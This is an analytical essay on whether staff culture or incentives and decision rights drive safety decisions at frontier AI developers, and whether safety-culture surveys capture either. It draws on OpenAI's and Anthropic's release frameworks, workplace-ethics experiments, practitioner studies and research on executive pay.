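# What shapes safety decisions at AI developers, and whether safety culture surveys capture it

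## Safety decisions at AI developers and two ways of explaining them

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini), decide how much risk to accept when they choose how long to test a model, who can use it, when to release it and whether to pause its training. These are safety decisions, meaning choices by an AI developer that change the risk its systems pose. The most serious risks these developers list are help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control over the AI system.

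People disagree about what shapes safety decisions at AI developers. Some point to safety culture, roughly the values and habits of the staff, which employers in many industries try to measure with questionnaires. Others point to money, competition and authority. The two explanations suggest different ways to improve decisions: a company could hire and train people differently, or it could instead change bonuses, launch schedules and who has the authority to block a decision.

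### From training to release

Several large developers have published policies on how these decisions should be made. These policies, called frontier safety frameworks, set out which model capabilities call for which safeguards ("frontier" means the most capable models of the day). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, covers twelve of them, the earliest from September 2023. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, but only nine contain conditions for halting a release and only eight for halting development. According to METR's lists, six developers have both kinds of condition (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) and one, Cohere, has neither. Anthropic has replaced its policy since METR's count.

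The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one. OpenAI (2026) has issued a separate document to show how its practices fit that law and the European Union's code of practice, while keeping its older framework as the foundation of its own approach.

That older document, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), lays out the path step by step. OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: making biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. For each, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and the "Critical" threshold if it opens a new route. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds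 of billions of dollars. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if, among other things, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

Developers can first decide to stop during training. If forecasts suggest an unfinished model could already pose a severe risk, staff pick a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and assess it. If a model reaches the level OpenAI calls Critical, the company commits to halt further development until it has specified which safeguards and security controls would be adequate for that level.

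Someone must also decide whether the framework covers a given model, because a model it doesn't cover skips all the later steps. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) for internal use if they substantially advance the frontier. It may not cover a minor update. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from across the company, decides doubtful cases.

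Covered models then go through automated tests, with warning levels that staff set in advance. Testers approximate what a determined attacker could get out of a model by using a version that rarely refuses requests. OpenAI still treats each round of results as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may later find ways to draw out more.

The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which compares them with the thresholds and also weighs how sound the test was. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that the evidence is too thin to tell. If it needs more evidence, it can recommend a "deep dive", further testing such as laboratory trials or attacks on the model by outside experts.

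If the model has reached High, staff write a second report on how harm could occur, which safeguards are in place to prevent it, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group may recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them too weak and propose other conditions. At this stage, the company can restrict access to trusted customers, limit how much they use the model, or block whole classes of request. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as it can while still reducing the risk, which slightly favors going ahead.

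The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the decision. A decision right is the recognised authority to approve, delay or stop a release. The people closest to the test results advise but do not hold this right. OpenAI states that leadership can decide without the advisory group, which has no power to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's chair and, for one-year terms, its members. The board sits above the chief executive and may reverse a decision. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described the board's Safety and Security Committee as having the authority to delay a release until the company resolves safety concerns.

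Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), by contrast, the chief executive shares final approval with a Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who carries out the policy. The two approve a Risk Report every three to six months, along with any development or release plans that depend on it, and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in choosing directors. They need approval from the board and the trust only when the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risks that other developers' models impose anyway.

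After releasing a model, OpenAI reviews whether its protections are sufficient if it finds reasonable evidence that a safeguard is failing. A significant change, such as letting customers retrain the model, can also lead OpenAI to repeat the tests.

The rules are also changing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework after Astra, a model then in preparation, neared the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, much of the text dated back to 2023, and OpenAI presented the change as a wider tightening of standards rather than a response to one incident. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into three stages: research inside closed computing environments, internal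 deployment under close monitoring, and external deployment. A separate stage for internal use makes sense because a model that can act on a network can do damage before customers can use it.

### What staff share, and what surrounds them

The term "safety culture" came into use in 1986, when an international group of nuclear safety advisers reviewed the Chernobyl accident. Definitions have multiplied since. In the sense that matters for AI developers, safety culture is the shared values, assumptions and habits that affect how an organisation handles risk. Safety climate, which most surveys measure, is narrower. It is how staff perceive their organisation's safety policies, procedures and practices at a given time.

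Safety climate can improve while safety culture stays the same. Suppose a developer opens a new channel for reporting concerns in March, and the chief executive praises the first person to use it. In April, staff fill in a questionnaire, and nearly everyone agrees that management takes safety reports seriously. This shared perception is part of the climate, and it has improved. In May, a tester gets a strange result four days before a launch. Everyone in the meeting, including the tester, assumes that the launch will go ahead on schedule unless she can prove the model dangerous, and nobody asks the launch team to prove it safe. That assumption about the burden of proof is part of the culture, and it predates the new channel. The questionnaire had no item on it, because people rarely report an assumption they have never noticed making.

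Safety decisions also depend on incentives and environmental factors, which are separate from anyone's values. An incentive is anything that makes one choice more rewarding than another for the person or organisation choosing, such as money, status, career or market position. An environmental factor is a condition surrounding the decision-maker, such as deadlines, rivals, regulation, reporting lines or available staff. The two often occur together. For example, a competitor's launch next week is an environmental factor, and the customers a company would lose by launching later give it an incentive to hurry. Decision rights are also an environmental factor. Whether a tester dreads or welcomes a release makes no difference to it if the tester cannot hold it back and nobody above them listens.

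### Two explanations

The first explanation is that safety decisions follow from what people in the organisation value and take for granted. The frameworks leave a lot of room for those values to affect decisions. OpenAI, for example, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk, but no formula can determine from a test score whether they do. Someone has to decide whether a borderline result is worth recording, and then whether it is noise. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), an essay that applies lessons from industrial disasters to AI, describes culture as shaping which safety actions people can see and regard as legitimate. Its example is cockpit culture, which permits a junior pilot to override a senior one. If this explanation is right, two developers with the same rivals, pay and rules would still make different choices if their values differed, and replacing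 a company's leaders would change what it does.

The rival explanation attributes safety decisions to the decision-maker's position, not their character. A decent person who becomes chief executive may face a competitor about to launch, a date promised to customers, and employees whose shares rise with growth, while having sole authority to accept whatever risk remains. On this account, nearly anyone in that position would make the same choice, and the outcome can be bad without anyone being careless or greedy. The gains from launching come soon and go to the company, while the possible harm is uncertain and falls largely on outsiders. Anthropic reasons similarly about the whole industry, arguing that if one developer paused while others pressed on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. Kroll and colleagues describe AI organisations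 in which targets reward releases and growth and safety reviewers lack a veto, though they offer this as a diagnosis and do not measure how common it is. If they are right, replacing leaders would change little, while a later deadline or a veto for the advisory group would change a good deal.

Either explanation can be stated so loosely that no evidence could count against it. The cultural explanation is circular if someone infers a weak culture from a bad decision and then uses that culture to explain the decision. The incentive explanation has a similar problem if incentives include status, because its defender can always say that a cautious engineer was merely earning colleagues' respect. What colleagues respect depends on what they value, and those values are what the first explanation calls culture. To test either explanation, a researcher has to identify the values or rewards separately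 from the decision they are supposed to explain.

Culture and incentives are hard to separate because each produces the other. Leaders who care about safety can build incentives for it. Anthropic, for example, publishes safety goals partly as what it calls a "forcing function", so that work at odds with immediate commercial priorities gets done. Conversely, if a company promotes people who ship on time, newcomers learn what it values, and those who object may leave. After some years, those who remain may sincerely believe that speed is right. An interviewer would then record that belief as a cause of the company's decisions, even though the promotion rules created it.

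The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank shows how hard it is to separate the effects of incentives and culture, even after a failure. According to Kroll and colleagues, an internal stress test revealed that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates, and the risk department responded by changing core assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, losses on bond sales set off the run that brought the bank down. Kroll and colleagues blame both incentives for short-term profit and a culture that rejected unwelcome information. They may well be right, but one bank's history cannot show how much harm either would have done alone.

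Following the sociologist Susan Silbey, Kroll and colleagues also warn against treating culture as an operating system that managers can install. A culture may make it acceptable to raise a concern or refuse to proceed, but whether doing so changes anything depends on authority, incentives and whether the organisation agreed beforehand to treat such a concern as decisive.

### Two questions and the evidence they need

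What shapes safety decisions and whether a staff survey can detect it are separate questions, though people often confuse them. Culture might drive every safety decision, yet a survey could miss it and capture only staff's current perceptions of safety. If incentives matter most, a survey might still detect their influence, because staff notice when teams skip testing to meet deadlines.

A survey also averages the answers of hundreds or thousands of employees, while at OpenAI and Anthropic one or two executives give the final approval. The average may be a fairly good measure of whether bad news reaches senior management, but it is a much weaker guide to what the chief executive will do with that news.

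The best evidence about what shapes safety decisions would come from cases where one influence changed and the others did not, such as the same leaders before and after a new bonus plan, or several developers facing the same rival launch. Without such cases, researchers would want records from the time of the decision, especially of what the advisory group recommended and what the chief executive then did. To test whether safety culture surveys capture these influences, they would need survey scores from many organisations and a count of what happened afterwards. This would be difficult for AI, because METR found only twelve developers with a published framework, and the disasters those frameworks exist to prevent are hopefully too rare to count. Researchers would have to use lesser outcomes, such as skipped tests, overruled warnings or security incidents.

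Most of that evidence is held inside the companies. OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for major releases, with redactions where it sees a need. Its framework gives employees, but not outsiders, the right to ask for a summary of the advisory group's recommendation. Anthropic gives the full Risk Report to at least 200 employees and publishes a redacted version. It also commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but not of whether its decisions were good. Its policy requires a full external review of a Risk Report only if the trust asks for one, or if the models are above a high capability threshold and the public version leaves out a great deal.

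The public sees a lopsided sample of these decisions. Releases are visible, but quiet delays and warnings withdrawn after a talk with a manager usually are not. Former employees can fill some of the gaps, and Anthropic has committed not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. But people who leave and speak out differ from those who stay, so a researcher who hears only from them learns mainly about disputes that ended in a resignation.

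## Personal values and surroundings in ethical decisions at work

AI developers keep most of their records private, but psychologists have studied for decades why employees in other workplaces lie, cheat or cut corners. This research is relevant to the dispute over values and incentives because it measures both people and their surroundings. *Rotten Apples, Bad Barrels and Sticky Situations* (Barends, Capezio and colleagues, 2019) reviews it for the CIPD, the British professional body for human resources. The review defines unethical behaviour as any action by a member of an organisation that violates widely accepted moral norms.

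A safety decision at an AI developer need not be unethical in this sense. For example, an executive who releases a model after four weeks of testing instead of eight breaks no norm that most people would recognise. The nearest match in this research is pro-organisational unethical behaviour, in which people break moral rules to benefit their employer, such as by withholding information about a product from the public. Findings about employees who steal or sabotage equipment apply less well to safety decisions.

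### The person, the issue and the organisation

*Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) is the best-known meta-analysis of ethical decisions at work. It combines the results of 136 studies to estimate how strongly unethical choices are associated with their possible causes, which it sorts into three groups: the person ("apples"), the moral issue at stake ("cases") and the organisation ("barrels").

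The table lists the main factors in each group and the sizes that Barends and colleagues assign them in their summary of this and related meta-analyses. On the usual scale for correlations, 0.1 is small, 0.3 moderate and 0.5 large. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation a factor accounts for, so a moderate factor accounts for about 9%.

| Group | Factor | Unethical choices | Size |
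|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Machiavellianism (cynicism about others and readiness to manipulate them) | More | Moderate |
| Person | Relativism (belief that moral principles depend on the situation) | More | Moderate |
| Person | Idealism (concern for everyone an action affects) | Fewer | Moderate |
| Person | Tendency to blame outside events | More | Small |
| Issue | Harm that is severe, likely, close by and soon | Fewer | Moderate |
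| Issue | Agreement among peers that the act is wrong | Fewer | Moderate |
| Organisation | Climate of self-interest | More | Moderate |
| Organisation | Climate of care for others, or of following rules | Fewer | Moderate |
| Organisation | Code of ethics that managers enforce | Fewer | Moderate |
| Organisation | Code of ethics that merely exists | Little difference | Very small |

Two of these results matter particularly for AI developers. A frontier safety framework resembles a code of ethics, and if the comparison holds, publishing one will do little unless someone enforces it. Most features of the issue also make ethical decisions less likely. The harms that frontier frameworks address would be enormous, but a given release is unlikely to cause them, the victims would be strangers, and the damage could come months later. Developers also disagree about how much testing is enough, so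 a manager who cuts it short won't necessarily have colleagues who think this is wrong.

The table doesn't show whether the person or the organisation matters more. Most of the factors have correlations of similar size, and a correlation depends on how much a factor varies among the people studied. If a thousand employees of one company all face the same launch date, the date can't explain any difference between them, even if it changed what every one of them did, but differences in their characters will show up in the results. A study across a hundred companies with different deadlines might find the reverse. Kish-Gephart and colleagues called for more research that examines several sets of causes together.

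Experiments have the opposite bias, toward surroundings. Researchers can easily add or remove supervision but can't give someone a new character, so they can test surroundings more cleanly and often more dramatically. Barends and colleagues, for instance, report a large effect of monitoring in a meta-analysis of experiments. The effect of surroundings can also depend on character. In one set of studies, people at risk of exclusion from their group were more willing to break rules for the organisation, but only if they cared a lot about belonging.

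Another limitation of their review is that it was designed to include only studies with medium or large effects, so it is a poor guide to how many plausible causes have no effect. Some of its entries rest on a single small experiment and are hard to reconcile. In an experiment with 63 managers, happy managers gave in more readily to a superior's unethical request, but in another experiment, so did frustrated and fearful people.

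Many of the studies behind the meta-analysis measure intentions, which participants report themselves after reading about an imagined situation. Someone who says they would report a colleague's fraud has not had to face that colleague afterwards. When participants also rate their company's ethics in the same questionnaire, a bad mood may make both sets of answers more negative, creating a correlation even if neither affects the other. Kish-Gephart and colleagues unexpectedly found that several factors predicted real behaviour better than they predicted intentions, although these problems would suggest the opposite. They suggested that some unethical acts are impulsive and lack the deliberation that an imagined situation encourages. Impulse probably matters less in a release decision, which takes weeks and many meetings, than in the small acts that feed into it, such as a tester's choice to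 close a strange log file without investigating.

### Hurry

Darley and Batson ran the classic experiment on time pressure (*From Jerusalem to Jericho*, 1973) with students at Princeton Theological Seminary. They sent each student alone to another building to give a short talk, either on jobs for seminary graduates or on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help an injured stranger. An assistant told some students that they were already late, some to go straight over, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

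Sixty-three percent of the students with time to spare offered some help, compared with 45% of the middle group and 10% of those who were late. The measures of the students' religious outlook didn't predict who would stop. Fifty-three percent of those about to speak on the Good Samaritan helped, compared with 29% of the others. Darley and Batson treated this difference as no effect because it was not statistically significant.

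A study of 40 students cannot show that character has no effect, though this result is often cited as proof of that. The late group was so small that its 10% represents one person. Greenwald argued in 1975 that the data fit a real effect of the parable better than no effect, and a gap of 24 percentage points would be important if real. The students had also all chosen to train for the ministry, so they probably differed less in their concern for others than a random group would.

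A hurried person may focus only on the task and not recognise that the man is in trouble, or they may recognise it and feel torn because somebody else is depending on them. Batson and colleagues tested the second possibility in 1978 by varying how much the experimenter needed the participant to arrive. Most hurried students passed by when they believed their data were essential to the study, but most stopped when they believed the data hardly mattered. The hurried students who walked past were apparently keeping a promise, and an engineer who skips a test to meet a deadline that colleagues are counting on may be doing the same.

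Evidence that hurry makes people dishonest is weaker. Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer reported in 2012 that people lied more about a die roll when they had to answer quickly, but Van der Cruyssen and colleagues (2020) repeated one of the experiments twice and did not find the effect. Barends and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 119 studies outside the laboratory, in which people short of time, support or resources also behaved worse at work, but they give it the lowest quality grade they accept. The link might arise because resentful employees both complain of shortages and misbehave, and the misbehaviour studied includes much that has nothing to do with safety.

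### Specific targets

Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma studied targets in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (2004). Participants made words from a set of letters over several rounds and scored their own work, so they could claim words they hadn't made. The researchers told one group to do its best, gave a second a specific, difficult target, and gave a third the same target with a cash reward for meeting it. They later compared the claims with the actual words. People who missed a target, with or without a cash reward, overstated their results more often than people told to do their best, and were most likely to do so when they had fallen just short.

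A target turns a score into a pass or a fail. If the target is nine words, someone who found eight can pass by inventing one, while someone who found four would have to invent five. Someone told only to do their best gains almost nothing from inventing a word, because eight and nine are nearly the same result.

Barends and colleagues rate the effect as small and attribute it to extremely difficult goals combined with money, although Schweitzer and colleagues found it without money too. The experiment also had trivial stakes and no victim. Locke and Latham, whose research established that specific goals raise performance, complained in 2009 that critics of goal-setting relied too much on anecdotes. Both sides can be right, since the same target can increase both honest work and false claims.

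AI developers set targets for launches, but their safety rules contain targets too. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires a second report, on safeguards, only for models that reach the High threshold. A team whose result falls near that threshold is in much the same position as the player with eight words. It doesn't need to lie, because it can question the test, rerun it or call the result noise, and sometimes it will be right to do so. Pay and careers determine how much a launch is worth to the people making that judgement, but the near miss would tempt them even if their pay were fixed.

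### When a choice becomes a business matter

In *Ethical Fading* (2004), Tenbrunsel and Messick argue that people deceive themselves about what they are choosing and stop seeing the moral side of the decision. They named this process "ethical fading". For example, someone might describe layoffs as "right-sizing", or take a series of small steps, each only slightly worse than the last. They can then act against their own values without feeling any conflict, because they don't see that those values apply.

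Their earlier experiments, in *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (1999), show how surroundings can bring this about. Participants played managers in a polluting industry whose companies had agreed to run expensive equipment to clean their emissions. Some learned that nobody would check, while others learned that enforcement would be weak, with little chance of an inspection and a small fine. Those facing weak enforcement kept the agreement less and were more likely to see the choice as a business decision rather than an ethical one.

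With no inspections, the managers treated honouring the agreement as an ethical question, and many thought they should do it. The prospect of a fine led them to weigh the financial costs instead. If running the equipment costs $20,000 and breaking the agreement carries a 10% chance of a $50,000 fine, the expected fine is only $5,000, so a manager who thinks in these terms switches the equipment off. Weak enforcement can therefore lead to less compliance than no enforcement. A severe penalty would bring compliance back, but for financial reasons.

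Gneezy and Rustichini found a similar pattern outside the laboratory in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). When Israeli day-care centres introduced a small fine for collecting children late, late pickups roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents presumably cared about the staff as much as before, but lateness had become something they could buy. Neither study proves that a fine for AI developers would backfire. Unlike a day-care fine, legal penalties also bring publicity and lawsuits.

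Other research supports the idea that people need to be able to justify their behaviour to themselves. Barends and colleagues report that the availability of self-justifications, such as minimising the harm or blaming the victim, has a large effect. The evidence for the obvious remedy, reminding people of their moral standards, is weaker. The review by Barends and colleagues lists moral reminders as moderately effective. But in 2018, Verschuere and colleagues reported that about two dozen laboratories had repeated a famous experiment in which recalling the Ten Commandments reduced cheating, and had not found the reduction.

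Ethical fading makes it harder to choose between values and surroundings as explanations for behavior. The managers in the pollution experiment behaved worse, but this didn't require worse values, and they could have scored perfectly on a questionnaire about their values. The same might happen at an AI developer when staff ask whether a model counts as a "minor update" or whether its score crosses a threshold. These are reasonable technical questions, but people can answer them without asking whether they should expose the public to the risk. No experiment has shown that this happens in release meetings.

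### What AI practitioners report

Most research on AI companies consists of conversations with their staff. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who build AI commercially. "Responsible AI" here covers work to make systems fair, explainable, private and safe. The researchers searched computer science databases and other collections, followed citations to and from the papers they found, and read every paper without help from generative AI. Five of the nine researchers work at Microsoft Research, so the review is partly an account of the industry by its own employees.

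Of the studies in the review, 106 used interviews (with an average of 27 participants), 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only three involved watching practitioners in their normal work, and only two included controlled experiments. The studies can therefore show what practitioners believe slows them down, but seldom what would happen if a company removed the obstacle.

Practitioners' beliefs about their workplaces are fairly consistent. In more than 120 of the 161 papers, companies gave responsible-AI work low priority compared with building and releasing products. Practitioners describe understaffed teams, with the engineers who could run fairness tests assigned to core model development. They often have to fit their checks into a product team's timetable, and some say this left time for only a superficial look at bias. When their work would cost money or delay a launch, leaders often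 resist it. Small companies report the problem more strongly because they are trying to survive. In some studies, practitioners said that colleagues had moved to other work because it had more resources.

Rakova and colleagues (2021) gave an early version of this account in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, based on interviews with 26 practitioners. They described organisations that mostly reacted to outside pressure and judged staff by measures that left out responsible-AI work. Malone-Gawu (2025), in *Beyond the Algorithm*, a doctoral dissertation based on interviews with nine practitioners, reports much the same pattern, with organisations putting speed and efficiency ahead of ethical reflection and seldom enforcing their ethical standards. The dissertation adds little independent support because its sample is small and its opening chapter already proposes that institutional incentives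 may reward rapid deployment over reflection.

Changes over time offer a rough test of the two explanations. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work. Later studies describe practitioners who understand these concerns and often call them important. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they saw a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. If a lack of concern had been the main obstacle, complaints about too little time and staff should have faded as concern grew, but Deng and colleagues still find them in papers from 2024 and 2025.

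This test has two weaknesses. First, people can be aware of responsible AI without caring about it, and the review separates knowing that it matters to a company from valuing it over speed. Second, practice improved along with awareness. Early studies found people testing for bias on their own initiative or after a scandal, while later ones describe regular procedures, specialist jobs and, in a few cases, performance targets for good documentation. Greater concern may have helped cause those changes, even though it didn't bring enough staff.

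Surroundings seem to have shaped practitioners' concern. European practitioners often traced their awareness to the EU's data protection law, while many in the United States and Britain traced theirs to company policies and public debate.

Deng and colleagues also collect four ways practitioners think they could persuade their teams and leaders to support the work. Practitioners could make the work easier, for instance with tools that explain which fairness measure fits a problem and that run inside existing software. They could also appeal to long-term profit and reputation, point to customers who are asking for the work, or cite regulation, including laws not yet in force. Practitioners in several studies found that explainability work gained support once customers visibly wanted it.

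All four arguments change leaders' incentives without changing their values. They show what practitioners think their leaders respond to, but not whether the arguments work. Many practitioners said that the appeal to profit tends to produce superficial compliance, and some studies describe companies adopting fairness tools for publicity or acting ethically only where it suited the business.

### How far to trust the practitioners' account

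People have a reason to blame their own failures on circumstances. Malle (2006) pooled 173 studies of how people explain their own and others' behaviour. Overall, he found almost no tendency for people to explain their own acts by the situation and others' acts by character, but the tendency did appear for negative events. When researchers ask why a bias test never took place, they are asking about a negative event, and an engineer can blame the schedule without mentioning that they found the test boring.

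Some admissions in the interviews are hard to dismiss as excuses. More than 120 papers in the review report that practitioners lacked the knowledge to do responsible-AI work properly, and researchers sometimes observed this directly. In one study, data scientists trusted charts they didn't understand and explained away suspicious behaviour in a model. In another, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. Practitioners like these would need training, since better values or a later deadline would not fully solve the problem.

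Responsible-AI practitioners who reach middle or senior leadership often direct new hires to product development too, which is stronger evidence that position matters. If people who chose this field make the same decision once they control a budget, that control probably influences the decision. But companies may also promote those who were least troubled by the trade-off, and the review cites only two studies for the pattern.

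Executives rarely appear in these studies, although they set the budgets and deadlines that other staff complain about. The main exception is a 2024 survey by Bughin of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe. According to Deng and colleagues, it found that organisations struggled to apply responsible-AI guidelines from large technology companies, mainly because the guidelines didn't correspond to particular stages of development. Practitioners, by contrast, blame their leaders. Interviews alone can't settle which explanation is right, but staffing records, launch schedules and lists of cancelled tests could help.

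The accounts also come mostly from companies unlike the ones that build frontier models. Most of the studies concern conventional machine learning, such as systems that score loan applicants or predict illness, and many deal with fairness. Deng and colleagues say that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind still need study, and suggest that the pace and stakes at these companies may produce different problems.

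The differences could have effects in either direction. OpenAI and Anthropic have written release procedures with named decision-makers, whereas the typical fairness specialist has to persuade a product manager who has no obligation to agree. A test for dangerous capabilities can delay a flagship model, so it gets more attention than a bias check on one feature of an app. Acting on the test's results is also harder, because a delay affects the whole company and its position against competitors. The people studied in the pollution experiment and the interviews made fairly modest decisions, and none had to choose whether to hold back a product that their company had spent years and billions of dollars preparing.

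## Pay, equity, targets and careers

Many practitioners say their employers reward launches but have no good way to reward safety work. Economists have studied this imbalance since 1991, when Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* examined how an employer should pay someone with several duties when it can measure only some of them.

In one of Holmstrom and Milgrom's examples, a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores. The teachers will spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on curiosity or writing. Pay makes people work harder, but it also moves their attention from one duty to another. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the case for rewarding one duty gets weaker as the duties that compete with it become harder to measure. Sometimes the best contract is a flat wage, even if the employer can measure one duty well and the worker would respond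 strongly to a bonus.

They use this result to explain why home-renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, though delays are common. A homeowner can check the completion date but can't easily measure attention to detail. They assume that contractors enjoy working up to a point, so contractors on a flat wage will divide their working time however the homeowner asks. Once punctuality earns a bonus, contractors put all their effort into it, because careful work pays nothing extra. AI developers are in a similar position, because it's easy to check whether a model came out on schedule but hard to measure how safe it is.

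### A worked example

Suppose an employee of an AI developer divides 10 units of effort between speed, *x*, and safety, *y*. Each unit of speed earns a reward β, which could be money or praise. Safety earns nothing from the employer, but the employee cares about it to a degree γ. They choose the split that maximises

βx + 2γ√y, where x + y = 10.

The square root means that each extra unit of safety work adds less than the one before, much as the first test of a model usually reveals more than the twentieth. Moving a little effort from speed to safety costs the employee β and gains them γ/√y. They stop when the two are equal, which gives

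y = (γ/β)².

If the formula gives more than 10, they spend all their effort on safety.

| Reward for speed (β) | Care for safety (γ) | Effort on safety | Effort on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

When the company doubles the reward for speed from 1 to 2, safety effort falls from 4 units to 1, even though the employee cares about safety (γ) as much as before. A survey that measured only γ would give the same result in both cases, but one that measured how staff perceive the company's priorities might detect the difference.

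Incentives and values both explain safety effort in this example. Effort depends on the ratio of γ to β, so the company could restore the lost effort by hiring people who care twice as much about safety. But nobody could predict the employee's behaviour from γ alone.

Longer hours wouldn't help either. If the employee can work beyond 10 units, but each extra unit is harder on them than the last, safety effort is still (γ/β)² as long as they do any speed work, and the extra hours go to speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that rewarding the measurable duty does less harm, and can even help, when one kind of work makes the other easier. For instance, an automated test suite may help engineers fix bugs faster and also catch dangerous behaviour.

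They also suggest splitting the jobs, with strong incentives for the worker whose output is easy to measure and flat pay for the other. A developer could protect the effort its testers put into testing by paying them a salary that doesn't depend on launches. But an executive whose wealth depends on growth may still decide how to act on their report.

### Injuries, recalls and executive pay

Field evidence on pay and safety comes mostly from industries where regulators count injuries or faulty products. Listed companies in these industries have a specific target, the profit that stock analysts forecast for them. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, combined forecasts and company accounts with workplace injury records from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Companies that met or only just beat the forecast had injury rates about 12% higher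 than other companies.

The comparison group included both companies that missed the forecast and companies that beat it comfortably. This makes it harder to attribute the difference to financial trouble, since a struggling company would be more likely to miss. Among companies that narrowly beat the forecast, injuries were also higher where discretionary spending, which includes training and oversight, had been cut or where employees produced more. But a company already working at full capacity might both narrowly beat its forecast and injure more people without any manager sacrificing safety to meet the forecast.

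In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), Caskey and Ozel report that the link between profit targets and injuries was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in workers' compensation, and in companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. In all three cases, managers had a stronger reason to think about injuries while trying to meet the profit target.

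Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015), in *Throwing caution to the wind*, studied chief executives' stock options, which give the holder the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. The holder can make a large profit if the share price rises, and doesn't have to use the option if it collapses. Morgenson (2015) reports in *Safety Suffers as Stock Options Propel Executive Pay Packages* that the study covered 386 chief executives between 2004 and 2011, at companies making health care products or consumer staples such as food. These two sectors accounted for more than 85% of the recalls reported by the US Food and Drug Administration.

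Companies whose chief executives received a larger share of their pay in options were more likely to have serious recalls, and had more of them. The link was weaker for founders and long-tenured chief executives, who often own many shares outright and may see the company's reputation as their own. The finding about founders is relevant to OpenAI and Anthropic, which are run by co-founders. But boards choose how to pay their chief executives, and a board that wants aggressive growth may both grant more options and tolerate more risk. In that case, the board's attitude would explain the link between options and recalls.

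A change in US accounting rules offers a cleaner test because it led companies to cut stock option grants for reasons unrelated to safety. From 2005, they had to count options as an expense. *CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct* used this change as a natural experiment, and the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are CEOs Encouraged to Take Too Much Risk?* (2020) reports that workplace misconduct became less frequent and less severe afterwards.

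Stock options for ordinary staff seem to have the opposite effect. *Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety* used the same accounting change and found that they lower injury rates, apparently because staff stay longer and cooperate more. Both results could be right, since a chief executive can raise the value of an option by taking risks with the whole company, while a factory worker can't, but may become more careful with experience. Engineers at AI developers are somewhere in between, because one tester's choice can affect a major release.

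### An experiment with both pay and culture

None of these studies separated the effect of pay from the effect of culture. *Incentives and culture in risk compliance* (Sheedy, Zhang and Tam, 2019) varied both in an experiment with 269 finance professionals in Australia.

Participants had an hour to consider up to 60 imaginary investments, with a short calculation for each. A risk policy limited the potential loss on any one investment, and 20 of the 60 broke the limit, however profitable they looked. PFL Research's *Profit-first culture study* adds that participants knew the researchers would check 20% of their transactions and penalise violations. Some participants earned cash based on their investments' expected profits, minus any penalties. Others received a fixed payment.

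The researchers created a culture by showing some participants a short description of their workplace and repeating it during the session. The Conversation's *Why bankers so often fail to comply with policies and regulations* quotes the profit-focused version, in which the manager talks often about the budget and rarely about the risk policy, top performers get away with breaking the rules, and risk managers have low status. In the risk-focused version, managers and co-workers put risk management first. A third group read no description.

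Fixed pay increased the share of people who complied by up to 25.1 percentage points compared with profit-linked pay. A risk-focused culture increased it by 16.3 points compared with a profit-focused one. Profit-linked pay had no statistically significant effect on productivity. PFL Research gives averages of 30.3 investments with it and 28.4 without it.

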